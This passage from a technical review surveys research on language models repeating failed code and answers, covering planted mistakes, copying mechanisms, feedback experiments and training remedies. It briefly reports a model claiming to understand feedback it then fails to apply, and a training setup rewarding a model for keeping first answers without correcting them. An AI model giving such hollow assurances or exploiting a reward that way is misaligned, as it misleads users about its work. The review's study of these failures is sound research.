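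For coding and maths, Nam and colleagues ran each model several times and planted its most common mistake. If a model always solved a maths problem, they planted a random whole number from 0 to 100. In multiple-choice tests, they planted a wrong option at random. The coding errors were therefore ones the model tended to make, as in real debugging, but a planted multiple-choice answer could be one the model would never have picked.

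### Wrong programs in the history

The coding problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each of three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems that it had failed on its first try, then had it try them again with and without the planted errors. Five planted turns lowered the success rate by an average of 36%, and one wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45%. (The 40% in the paper's introduction is roughly the average of the two.)

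These falls seem to be relative, like the paper's percentages for maths, so a model that solved 10 of its 50 problems without a history would solve about six when given one. Individual models may also differ widely from the average. On spatial maths problems, two planted turns cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 45.6% to 16.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64.9% to 38.1%, but Sonnet 4.6's only from 84.6% to 79.3%.

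Lack of ability can't explain the drop in coding scores, because the same model solved more of the same problems without any history. But the experiment can't show how planted errors affect problems that a model never solves, since a score of zero can't fall.

The planted replies might also have lowered accuracy because they were short. In the printed maths prompts, they give an answer with no working, and a model that imitated them would reason less. The user version has no such replies but lowered maths accuracy by about as much (39% against 37%), so brevity probably wasn't the main cause.

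### Planting a correct program

Correct earlier answers also reduced the variety of programs the models wrote. For five problems, Nam and colleagues took a working program, changed its method (for example, from a loop to recursion, in which a function calls itself), and planted the result in an earlier turn. Each model then solved each problem 50 times. The table gives the lowest and highest number of distinct programs across the five problems, counting programs as distinct if their text differs at all.

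| Model | No example | Five planted turns | User's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35–47 | 3–40 | 2–47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3–45 | 1–16 | 1–24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 38–45 | 50 |

After five planted turns, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program all 50 times on three of the five problems. On another problem, the number of different programs it wrote rose from 8 to 16, so the effect varies between problems even for the most affected model.

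Gemini's high counts may mean little, because it writes long comments that differ from run to run. A better measure is how often the models used the planted method. By the paper's table of counts, they did so in 41% of programs after five planted turns and 55% after a user's suggestion, compared with 5% when they had no example. (The paper's text gives 20% and 28%, but these appear to be average counts out of 50.)

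In one problem, three cards labelled a, b and c lie in some order, and the program must decide whether swapping at most one pair would put them in the order abc. The planted program looks up the answer in a list of all possible orders instead of working it out. Sonnet 4.6 returned this program exactly. GPT-4.1 added a comment and removed an unnecessary variable and a duplicate entry, none of which changed how the program behaved. If the planted program had been a failed one, GPT-4.1's answer would have been a near-copy.

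Following a working example is often sensible. One planted program used a neater method that GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 never found on their own, though Gemini 2.5 Pro often did. A model can also copy a method without copying its bugs. As printed in the paper, the planted program for the fifth problem calls its helper function by the wrong name and would crash. Sonnet 4.6's printed answer keeps the recursion but corrects the name.

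### Repeated mistakes in multiple-choice tests

In their experiment with the widest range in the number of planted turns, Nam and colleagues tested seven small open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They took the questions each model got wrong and counted how often its answer was the planted one. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick the planted one a third of the time.

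They also asked 50 of the questions 50 times each and calculated the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they are spread. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that choose option $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

It is 0 if the model picks the same option every time, 1 if it splits evenly between two options, and 2 if it picks all four equally often. These are the results for four of the models.

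| Model | Wrong answers matching the planted one, after 2 / 5 / 10 turns | Entropy with no history | Entropy after 2 / 5 / 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% / 94% / 98% | 0.89 | 0.65 / 0.14 / 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% / 90% / 99% | 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.20 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% / 72% / 77% | 1.16 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% / 90% / 94% | 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.07 / 0.02 |

For all seven models, more of the wrong answers matched the planted mistake as the number of copies increased, and entropy was lower after ten turns than after two. Entropy fell similarly when the planted answers were correct, so the drop shows that the models converged on an answer, not that the answer was wrong.

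Nam and colleagues also conclude that a model's initial ability gives it little protection. This fits GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on each spatial problem before the planted errors was only weakly correlated with its accuracy after them (0.13 for assistant turns). It fits Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less well. Their correlations were 0.52 and 0.73, and they tended to keep solving the problems they had solved reliably before. Difficulty seems to matter for Qwen3 4B too. Five planted turns lowered its score from 97% to 95% on an easier science test, but from 41% to 15% on GPQA Diamond.

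### Training with planted mistakes

As a remedy, Nam and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model generates answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. They put wrong answers into the training prompts, so the model earned its reward by ignoring them. They trained three small models on two multiple-choice tests, one of science reasoning and one of social reasoning, then tested them on these and four others.

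With three planted assistant turns, the models scored on average 43% higher than models that had the same training without planted errors. With a wrong suggestion from the user, they scored 60% higher. The gains varied by model and type of test. Gemma 2 2B rose from 29% to 46% on the reasoning tests. Qwen3 4B stayed at about 58% on those but rose from 47% to 65% on the social tests. None of the training or testing involved code.

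The training helped much less with a model's own successive mistakes. In one test, the models attempted each question three times in a row, seeing their real earlier answers but getting no feedback. Qwen3 4B scored 54% on GPQA Diamond both before and after the training. Gemma 2 2B did benefit, scoring 35% compared with 27% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a social reasoning test, the planted errors changed no model's score by more than two points. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "not always effective" at improving self-correction. They say self-correction is hard because a model's past mistakes mislead it and because it may be unable to solve the problem at all. Their training addresses only the first difficulty, so many debugging loops would continue if the model can't find the bug.

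### When the history says the program failed

In the pigeonholing conversations, the user repeats the question without saying that the last answer was wrong, so a model might reasonably take this as a request to confirm it. In debugging, the user reports a failure, which should make the model less likely to return the same program. The 36% drop may therefore overstate the harm that a failed program does after the user has clearly reported the failure.

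*Feedback That Backfires* tests this case, but only on three very small models, each with at most half a billion parameters. It made one small change to a correct Python function so that the function failed its tests, put the broken function in the history with Python's real output, and measured the probability that the model would write the same function again. That probability rose in all three models, and the odds of each token in the failed program nearly tripled on average.

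The experiment also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the message's effect from the code's. The error message pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, but the presence of the code pushed them towards it about 61 times as strongly.

A model can become more likely to repeat a wrong answer without actually repeating it. A parallel test gave six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters failed tool calls, which are one-line commands to other software. All six became more likely to write the failed call again, but under greedy decoding two of them never reproduced it exactly. Larger models in the same family copied less. It is unknown whether the effect persists in models hundreds of times larger. The paper's projection of the model size at which it would vanish ranges from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters, depending on which model is left out.

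### How copying works and why it builds up

The usual explanation for this behaviour involves attention heads, components of a language model that carry information from earlier text forward to help predict the next token. *Feedback That Backfires* cites 2022 work by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Other heads lower that probability, which researchers call copy suppression.

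In the conversation about computing a median, `return s[` appears three times before the fifth answer, followed twice by `n // 2` and once by `(n - 1) // 2`. If the model writes `return s[` again, an induction head would make these two continuations more likely, and both have already failed. The correct line begins `return (s[`, so the model has to break the pattern right after `return` by writing `(` instead of `s`.

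Models also become more likely to copy text the more often it appears in their input. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), researchers repeated a sentence in a model's input and measured how likely the model was to write it again. The probability rose almost every time, an effect they called self-reinforcement, though it was weaker for sentences that were unlikely to begin with. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that in later models, even strings of random tokens approached a probability of one when repeated. That fits the multiple-choice results, where models adopted randomly chosen mistakes.

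*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) offers a reason why training might produce this. It describes a model trained on examples of a simple process that sometimes returned to its starting point. In one example in 1,000, the process did nothing but return. These rare examples made almost no difference at first, but once the model had returned to the start several times, its output looked increasingly like them, and it became nearly certain to return again.

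The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose that ordinary examples return to the start half the time (an invented figure). After $k$ returns in a row, the probability that the text is one of the endless loops is

$$P(\text{endless} \mid k) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.5^k}.$$

The probability that the text is in a permanent loop is about 51% after ten returns and 97% after 15, so the chance of another return rises from 50% at the start to 75% and then 98.5%. Real training data contains plenty of repetitive text, so a model may have learned that text that has repeated several times usually keeps repeating. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with wrong running totals.

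Many systems discard the least likely tokens before picking the next one, and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) points out that this truncation makes a nearly certain continuation completely certain. In their coding tests, Nam and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability. If one token alone had more than 95%, the model had to write it. This may have contributed to Sonnet 4.6's runs of 50 identical programs, although the same sampling settings produced more variety without a planted program.

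Most of these repetition experiments use text that repeats with nothing in between, whereas in debugging a complaint separates the copies. *Feedback That Backfires* found that repetition still built up when an error message followed every copy, at least for tool calls. The model was about 28 times as likely to write the same call again after two failures as after one, but a third failure only doubled that likelihood.

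### Bugs that models copy and bugs they remember

In some studies that report code models reproducing bugs, the bug was not in the input. For each of 546 real Java bugs, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models only the code before the faulty line. The paper reports that 44% of the models' buggy completions were identical to the historical bug (the counts in its table give about 40%), and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. Because the models could not have copied the bugs from the input, Guo and colleagues attribute the matches to buggy code memorised from training data.

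Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked that explanation by searching a public training collection for the buggy and corrected versions of 16,899 Java statements. Models wrote the buggy version most often when only that version was in the collection. But they also wrote it more often than the fix when neither was there, so memory explains only part of the result. Some bugs may be natural to write, for both models and programmers. If a loop starts from such a bug, clearing the conversation would remove the copies of it but not the model's tendency to write it.

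Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, planted a bug in half-written functions by reversing one operator, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and had models finish them. CodeGen-2B completed 54.9% of the functions correctly from the original code and 3.1% from the altered code, which was worse than the 9.3% it got right with no partial code. In about 90% of the failures that Dinh and colleagues describe, the model ignored the altered operator and wrote the continuation that would have suited the correct code, so copying was not the main problem. The model also could not change the earlier lines, as it could if it were rewriting a program for a user.

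The best evidence that larger models copy bugs comes from *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Kimi-K2 code that was reasonable in itself but wrong for the program it had to fit into. In one case, a function added two status values with `+` when the program needed `|`, which merges them bit by bit. The researchers read 1,250 failed answers and found that nearly 60% reproduced the bug. The models gave the copied tokens an average probability of 0.98.

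All four models did better when a blank replaced the faulty part. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 53% to 69%, and Kimi-K2's from 56% to 71%. Some of the gain may have come from the blank showing the models where to make the change, which a user's bug report often doesn't do. Each model ranked lowest, relative to the others, on bugs it had generated itself. Debugging loops consist of such bugs, so the multiple-choice tests, which used random errors, may underestimate how readily a model returns to its own errors.

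Copying alone can't explain these results, because models handled obvious errors much better than plausible ones. When Zhang and colleagues changed the `+` to a minus sign, GPT-4o corrected it, although it could have copied the minus sign just as easily. They also had the models explain 50 of the answers that had reproduced a bug, and in 98% of cases the model had not identified the bug. Models often seem to keep faulty code because they judge it to be correct. A failing test should help in such cases by showing that the code is wrong, but these models had no test results.

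### The missing link to debugging loops

Failed code in the history gives induction heads something to copy, and the experiments on small models show that its presence makes a model more likely to produce it again, even after an error message. None of these studies examined induction heads during a debugging loop or switched them off to see whether the loop stopped. *Feedback That Backfires* measured only the models' output probabilities, and other mechanisms could produce the same results.

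Switching off copying would also remove an ability that a model needs to repair code well. For example, most of the corrected median function is identical to the broken one. In the tool-call test, recording a failed call also made the correct call more likely, because the two shared most of their tokens, but it raised the probability of the failed call more.

Simple copying also explains some loops better than others. An induction head that matches strings of tokens would produce exact repeats. By itself, it would not produce a near-copy with every variable renamed, which keeps the old program's structure but not its text. It also would not produce the programs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the tree problem, which kept the same slow method through a complete change of technique.

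## Experiments that vary the correction the model receives

A model might repeat failed code because the user's correction doesn't specify what is wrong, or because the model can't use the information in the correction. Researchers have tested both possibilities by varying the correction and checking whether the next answer improves.

### Early tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 300 Python problems in *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation*. When a program failed, the model received the error message or an example input that produced the wrong output. It then briefly explained the fault and wrote a repair.

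Olausson and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 explained its own mistakes, repairing its code never solved more problems than spending the same number of tokens on new attempts. GPT-4 gained a little from repair. On a budget worth about 45 new attempts, it solved 71% of the problems, compared with 66% for new attempts alone. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 solved 54% of the problems, compared with 50% for new attempts. When human programmers wrote the explanations for GPT-4, 57% more of its repairs passed the tests than when it wrote its own.

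GPT-4 wrote the repairs in both cases, so it could fix many bugs that it had failed to diagnose. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding, from rebuilding ChatRepair, that GPT-3.5 almost never fixed a bug it had explained wrongly. GPT-4 already had a failing test before the programmers added anything, so the test alone was evidently not enough.

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected "counterfeits", wrong programs that pass some weaker check, and asked models to repair them, telling the models only that the program was incorrect. The median function would qualify, because it works on lists of odd length. In most settings, the models repaired counterfeits less often than they solved the same problems from scratch. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder 33B on the HumanEval exercises, where repair did better on 35 of 81 problems. The prompt included the failed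 program, so copying may explain some of the poor results.

Gu and colleagues found another likely reason when they asked models to predict what a counterfeit would output. The models often gave the output of a correct program instead. A model that made this mistake with the median function would predict 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and miss the bug. GPT-4 made the mistake much less often. It also distinguished counterfeits from correct programs about 80% of the time, while the other models did so about 60% of the time, not far above guessing.

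Current models are much stronger, and coding agents can often find a failing test for themselves. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents repairing software, and every combination of agent and model ran code. An agent that is told only "it still doesn't work" may therefore be able to reproduce the failure, unless the failure depends on something only the user has, such as their data or their browser. However, in controlled tests that included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents spent resources running code even on bugs where it didn't help.

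Stronger models still benefit from being told what is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 70% of the problems in a set of naturally occurring flawed answers without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%.

### Good feedback that models fail to use

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the feedback as good as they could, so that poor feedback would rarely be the cause of a failure. A solver model answered a question. If its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, and explained the mistake without revealing the right answer. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in its prompt.

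The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition maths, science, general knowledge and multiplication. Every solver fell short of its target accuracy, which it would have reached if it had used all the feedback successfully. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15–25% below the target on AIME, a maths competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA's science questions.

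The multiple-choice results most closely resemble a repetition loop. On GPQA, Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% with detailed feedback and about 86% when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" Each question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected one would find the right one by its fourth answer. On most of the roughly 14% of questions it still got wrong with the minimal feedback, Maverick must have kept choosing options it had already been told were wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that models often stuck to one or two options through many rounds of feedback.

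OpenAI's o4-mini classified the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved in four of the tasks. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the solver had failed to use good feedback. This category includes both models that ignore a correction and models that can't carry it out. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers as if they were in base 16, and none scored above 20%. A model that can't do that arithmetic will keep failing even when the feedback clearly identifies the wrong step.

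### Blocking repeated answers

Jiang and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 4 Scout and Maverick from repeating their old answers. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but hardly improved accuracy, because the new answers were often wrong too. In a stricter method, they had the model write 25 answers, discarded any that matched an earlier wrong answer, and picked one of the rest at random. If none were left, they picked from the original 25.

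This raised accuracy, but it still fell short of the target. On GPQA, the stricter method can hardly fail unless all 25 answers repeat rejected options round after round. The models were therefore apparently almost certain of a wrong answer on some questions. Blocking repeats would probably help less with code, which can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a four-option question. A filter that discarded exact repeats of the median function would still let through any number of near-copies.

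To test whether confidence explains the resistance, Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same final answer. They then compared the entropy across the groups with the improvement rate,

$$\frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{initial accuracy}}{1 - \text{initial accuracy}},$$

which is the share of initial errors that the model eventually corrected. It was close to zero when nearly all the answers agreed and between 0.4 and 0.8 when they varied most.

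This supports the idea that a confident model is harder to correct, but the test may be partly circular. By the paper's description, the prompt for the 50 samples already included the feedback, so a model that ignored the feedback and repeated its old answer 50 times would count as confident.

When Jiang and colleagues asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback, more than 95% of the replies were yes. More than 96% of the replies to a second question indicated that the model would update its view of the problem. The same models then failed to apply the feedback. Chat models readily answer yes to questions like these, so the replies may not show understanding. A reply such as "You're right, I see the problem now" is therefore not reliable evidence that the next program will be different.

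None of the nine tasks in *Feedback Friction* involved code. Most of the answers were a number, a letter or a name, and the feedback came from a model that knew the right answer. A user with a broken program often doesn't know the fix, but can run the program and show the model what it did. *Feedback Friction* is good evidence that models can repeat an answer after a clear correction, but its percentages don't apply to debugging.

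### A confident but wrong diagnosis

Users often include a guess about the cause of the bug. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* tested how a wrong guess affects models' repairs, using 538 faulty Python programs. Each model tried to fix each program once with a correct diagnosis, once with a confident diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code, and once with no diagnosis. The paper describes the diagnoses as human-generated, but its appendix contains prompts for producing them, so a model may have written them. The table gives the share of programs that passed all their tests.

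| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

With the correct diagnosis, Sonnet 4.6 fixed 175 programs that it failed to fix with the wrong one, and the reverse happened only 13 times. Some of this gap arose because the correct diagnoses helped by describing the necessary change in words. Comparing the wrong diagnosis with no diagnosis shows the harm more clearly. According to the paper's text, the wrong diagnosis was worse than none, but a figure caption limits this to the three open-weight models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder.

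In one case, a program tried to call the method `to_back`, but the name was misspelled `to_backt` in the method's definition. The wrong diagnosis blamed the code that handles right turns, so Qwen3-Coder rewrote that code and left the misspelling alone. A user who insisted that the sorting was at fault could make the median bug recur in the same way, because the model might rewrite the sort and return the same faulty last line.

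The models usually recognised the wrong diagnoses as wrong when asked about them separately. Asking a model to check a diagnosis before acting on it might therefore help, but the paper did not test this.

In the next experiment, the models started from programs that a wrong diagnosis had made worse and received a new wrong diagnosis on each of up to five passes. In one log, Qwen3-Coder was told to move a line into a function and, two passes later, to move it back out. It followed both instructions, and the program passed 3 of its 103 tests throughout.

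The models then had five passes to repair the damaged programs using only failing tests. Most of the programs never passed. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* calls this damage irrecoverable, which is too strong. The experiment included only programs that the models had already failed on repeatedly, and runs counted as failures if the model ran out of tokens before writing any code. A user could also restore the version from before the bad edits. In one case, where the model had run out of tokens and left an empty program, Qwen3-Coder wrote a correct one by the third pass.

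### Reports about an older version

The experiment by Gao and colleagues showed that a correct report can also mislead once the program has changed. The full experiment used one wrong and one correct version of the program for each of 27 tasks and compared several kinds of report, with five runs of each. The "traces" listed the number of tests passed and up to three failures. The results below are for Qwen2.5-14B, out of 135 runs in each case.

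| Report | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail result | 115 | 4 |
| Current trace | 120 | 4 |
| "Unavailable" | 126 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as a trace | 119 | 17 |
| Outdated trace | not tested | 34 |

The model broke 17 programs after receiving the neutral text, which contained no information about the code, so perhaps half of the harm from outdated traces came from giving the model a long message that seemed to call for an edit. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between 34 and 17 was not statistically significant, but the difference between 34 and 4 was.

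In the first column, more information did not always lead to more repairs. Qwen2.5-14B repaired the most programs without a report. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B did best with a current trace, repairing 113 programs compared with 97 without a report, but that difference could be due to chance. The tasks were short exercises that the larger model may have been able to solve without help.

The tasks harmed also differed between models. The outdated trace led Qwen2.5-7B to restore the incorrect shift of 12 in all five runs. Qwen2.5-14B kept the correct shift in that program but broke programs in 12 of the 27 tasks.

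### How much a complaint can rule out

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, compare corrections by how much they can reveal about where a bug is. Let $L$ be the faulty line, $b$ the bare verdict that the program failed, $y$ the value it returned, and $\tau$ a full trace, which records the values of the variables as the program ran. For a given test, the trace determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict. Each step can lose information but cannot add any, so

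$$I(L;b) \le I(L;y) \le I(L;\tau),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information about the faulty line, in bits. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities.

A verdict carries at most one bit and usually much less. Suppose a model is choosing among 1,000 equally likely edits, only one of which is right. Finding it takes about 10 bits. If the model tries one and hears only that it failed, 999 remain, and it has gained

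$$\log_2 1000 - \log_2 999 \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits}.$$

"It still doesn't work" is this kind of correction. For the median function, it rules out little beyond the program the model just wrote. If the model doesn't detect that its next program is a near-copy, the correction gives it no basis for rejecting that program.

The fuller complaint is that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3 and should return 2.5. Since 2.5 is not in the list, this rules out every program that returns a single element. Those programs include `s[n // 2]`, whatever the variable names, and `s[(n - 1) // 2]`, so the complaint rules out every failed answer in the example conversation. If the model repeats one of them after this complaint, it had the information to reject that answer and did not use it.

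The output has to come from the latest version. The fourth answer returns 2, which is too low. If the user repeated the first complaint, that the result was too high, the model might change the index in the wrong direction.

### Adding a current trace

Models often resubmit the same code even when they have the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. Adnan and Kuhn gave this information to four Qwen2.5 models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. In runs that still failed after five repair attempts, 28% of the resubmitted programs were identical to the previous one.

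In a more extreme case from the logs in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Qwen3-Coder returned the same program on six consecutive passes, although its prompt included a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The temperature was only 0.2 and the prompt contained no history, so this was close to the greedy loops that Wang-Lin and colleagues studied. On another problem, the model wrote three versions that failed the same 46 of 114 tests, then swapped two branches and passed all 114.

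Adnan and Kuhn's remedy was to add a full trace, with each value written as a comment beside the line that produced it. For the median function, this would look roughly as follows:

```python
def median(xs):         # xs = [1, 2, 3, 4]
    s = sorted(xs)      # s = [1, 2, 3, 4]
    n = len(s)          # n = 4
    return s[n // 2]    # returns 3, expected 2.5
```

The comments show that the sorted list and its length are correct, so the error must be in the last line. The comments save little work in a four-line function, but without them the model would have to calculate every value in a longer program itself, and even a small error rate adds up over many steps.

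Adnan and Kuhn gave each model six more attempts at the tasks that ordinary repair had failed to solve. The attempts were either independent or part of a new repair run with traces. The table combines the results for all four models.

| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Identical resubmissions, without trace | Identical resubmissions, with trace | Solved by independent attempts | Solved with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
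| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 28% | 8% | 227 | 299 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 23% | 6% | 20 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | not reported | not reported | 29 | 22 |

The drop in identical resubmissions is large, but the comparison exaggerates it. The figures without a trace come only from runs that never succeeded, while those with a trace include runs that did. The runs with traces also began with a new program, and about 96 of the 299 BigCodeBench successes came from that first program, before the model had seen any trace. (The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 26.7% for traces on BigCodeBench, but 299 of 1,014 is 29.5%.)

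Adding a trace for every failing test led to fewer solved BigCodeBench tasks (261) than adding a trace for only one (299). A user with ten failing tests may therefore get better results by sharing the trace from just one.

On LiveCodeBench, repair with traces did no better than independent attempts. Some of the tests are hidden, and when one fails the model is told only that it failed, so there is nothing to trace. But traces made almost no difference on the visible tests either. Repaired code passed them on 28.5% of the unsolved tasks with traces and 27.8% with ordinary repair. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that failures on competition problems come more often from a wrong method or a misread problem than from a coding mistake. For instance, a trace of DeepSeek-R1's slow tree program could have shown a correct value on every line.

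## Training experiments that create or reduce repetition

Adnan and Kuhn's Qwen2.5 models often resubmitted the same program even when their prompts contained the failing input and both outputs. The models' training could explain some of this. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method that Nam and colleagues adapted, usually rewards each answer on its own, such as for passing tests, and then ends the exercise, so the model gets no practice at responding to a failure.

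### Training on single answers

In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way on maths problems, then asked it to try again whenever it was wrong. When the model got a question wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in nearly 70% of cases.

They also compared released models before and after other groups' reinforcement learning. The share of effective answers fell in every comparison, from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. The smaller model was already repeating most of its answers, so training strengthened a tendency it had from the start. (Five identical answers would give a share of 20%, so the 15.4% probably involves longer conversations or answers that the software couldn't read.)

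Licheng Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to a loss of variety, because training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. If $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and $H$ is the entropy of the answers in bits, the chance that two independent answers match is

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \ge 2^{-H}.$$

Low entropy therefore guarantees frequent repeats. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 93% of the time (an invented figure). Five independent attempts would all produce that answer about 70% of the time, since $0.93^5 \approx 0.70$. The model doesn't need to copy from the conversation to repeat itself, and a new conversation would probably produce the same answer again. The experiment doesn't establish that low entropy is the whole cause, because the model's earlier answers were also in its context.

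Their remedy was to train on whole conversations. After each wrong answer the model saw all its earlier attempts and a message such as "Try Again". A correct answer earned less the later it came, and the model lost reward for repeating itself. With $T$ attempts, $E$ of them effective, the penalty was

$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its size. For code, the penalty would depend on what counts as a repeat. The five failed answers in the median conversation contain three different texts, for a penalty of $0.4\lambda$, but only two different results, for a penalty of $0.6\lambda$. A model could reduce a penalty based on text just by renaming variables.

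After this training, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved 88.5% of the main set of maths problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after training on single answers and 52.3% before either kind of training. The largest gain over single-answer training was 14%. During training, the share of effective answers rose from 80% to over 90%, though some of that rise may reflect problems that the model solved sooner. The nine test sets cover maths, science and general knowledge, but not programming.

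### Models that learn to leave their answers alone

Practice with second attempts does not automatically teach a model to revise. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of teaching Google's Gemini models to correct themselves in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before its second attempt, the model was told only that there might be an error, not whether its first answer was wrong.

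Before fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of maths problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second, because it changed many correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tuned it on pairs of answers, training it to reproduce a right answer after seeing a wrong one. They also included pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage it from changing correct answers. The resulting model scored 55.0% on both attempts because it broke no correct answers and fixed no wrong ones.

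Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts had a similar result. Scores on both attempts rose, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model increasingly kept its first answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to solve those problems on the first attempt and then leave the answer unchanged. The second strategy doesn't help when the model gets a new problem wrong.

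Their method, SCoRe, makes that strategy less rewarding. In its first stage, the model earns reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This stops it from succeeding simply by improving the first answer. In the second stage both answers count, and the second earns a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing an answer earns $\alpha$, breaking one costs $\alpha$, and leaving a result unchanged earns no bonus.

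For code, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short Python exercises and tested it on HumanEval. The trained model went from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second, while the original went from 53.7% to 56.7%. Fine-tuning on pairs of programs made Gemini much better at repairing another model's programs (59.8%, up from 47.3%), but the skill evidently did not carry over to its own, where it went from 56.1% to 54.3%. The wrong programs in the training pairs came from Gemini before the training, and its mistakes may have changed afterwards. Nam and colleagues' training on planted errors had a similar weakness.

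This experiment shows how training can reward inaction, but not that Gemini would have ignored a user's complaint, since leaving an answer alone is often sensible when nobody has reported a failure. A tendency to repeat answers can also make later training harder. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.2 1B made no change in 99% of the cases where its second answer was wrong. The paper suggests that pass-or-fail rewards are a poor fit for such a model. If a model almost always repeats its first answer, training has few successful revisions to reinforce. The paper's own method also rewards partial progress.

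### Hiding part of the failed program

Some early code models often copied their failed programs. *CYCLE* (Ding, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models on the HumanEval exercises, giving each model the problem, its own faulty program and the test results. CodeGen returned an exact copy of the faulty program in 42.2% of cases and StarCoder in 64.8%.

The researchers wanted to train models on this kind of input, with a correct program as the target. But when they simply included the faulty code, the models learned to copy it. Training rewards each correctly predicted token, and only a few tokens contain the fix. In the median function, for example, a model that copies everything except the last line gets most of the target right.

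Ding and colleagues hid parts of the faulty programs that models were learning to fix, so that the models would copy less and rely more on the problem and the test results. They also mixed in ordinary code-writing examples to keep the models' first attempts from getting worse. The complete method improved results by up to 63.5% in relative terms across four models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters. Hiding code may not account for all of that gain, because the models also received new training on correct programs and error messages.

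### Training on test results

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied reinforcement learning to a task close to a real debugging exchange. Meta's Llama 3.1 models wrote a program for a competition problem, and software ran it on a few visible tests. If the program failed, the model received the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, or a traceback or timeout notice, and tried again. It had three attempts, with all its earlier programs in the prompt.

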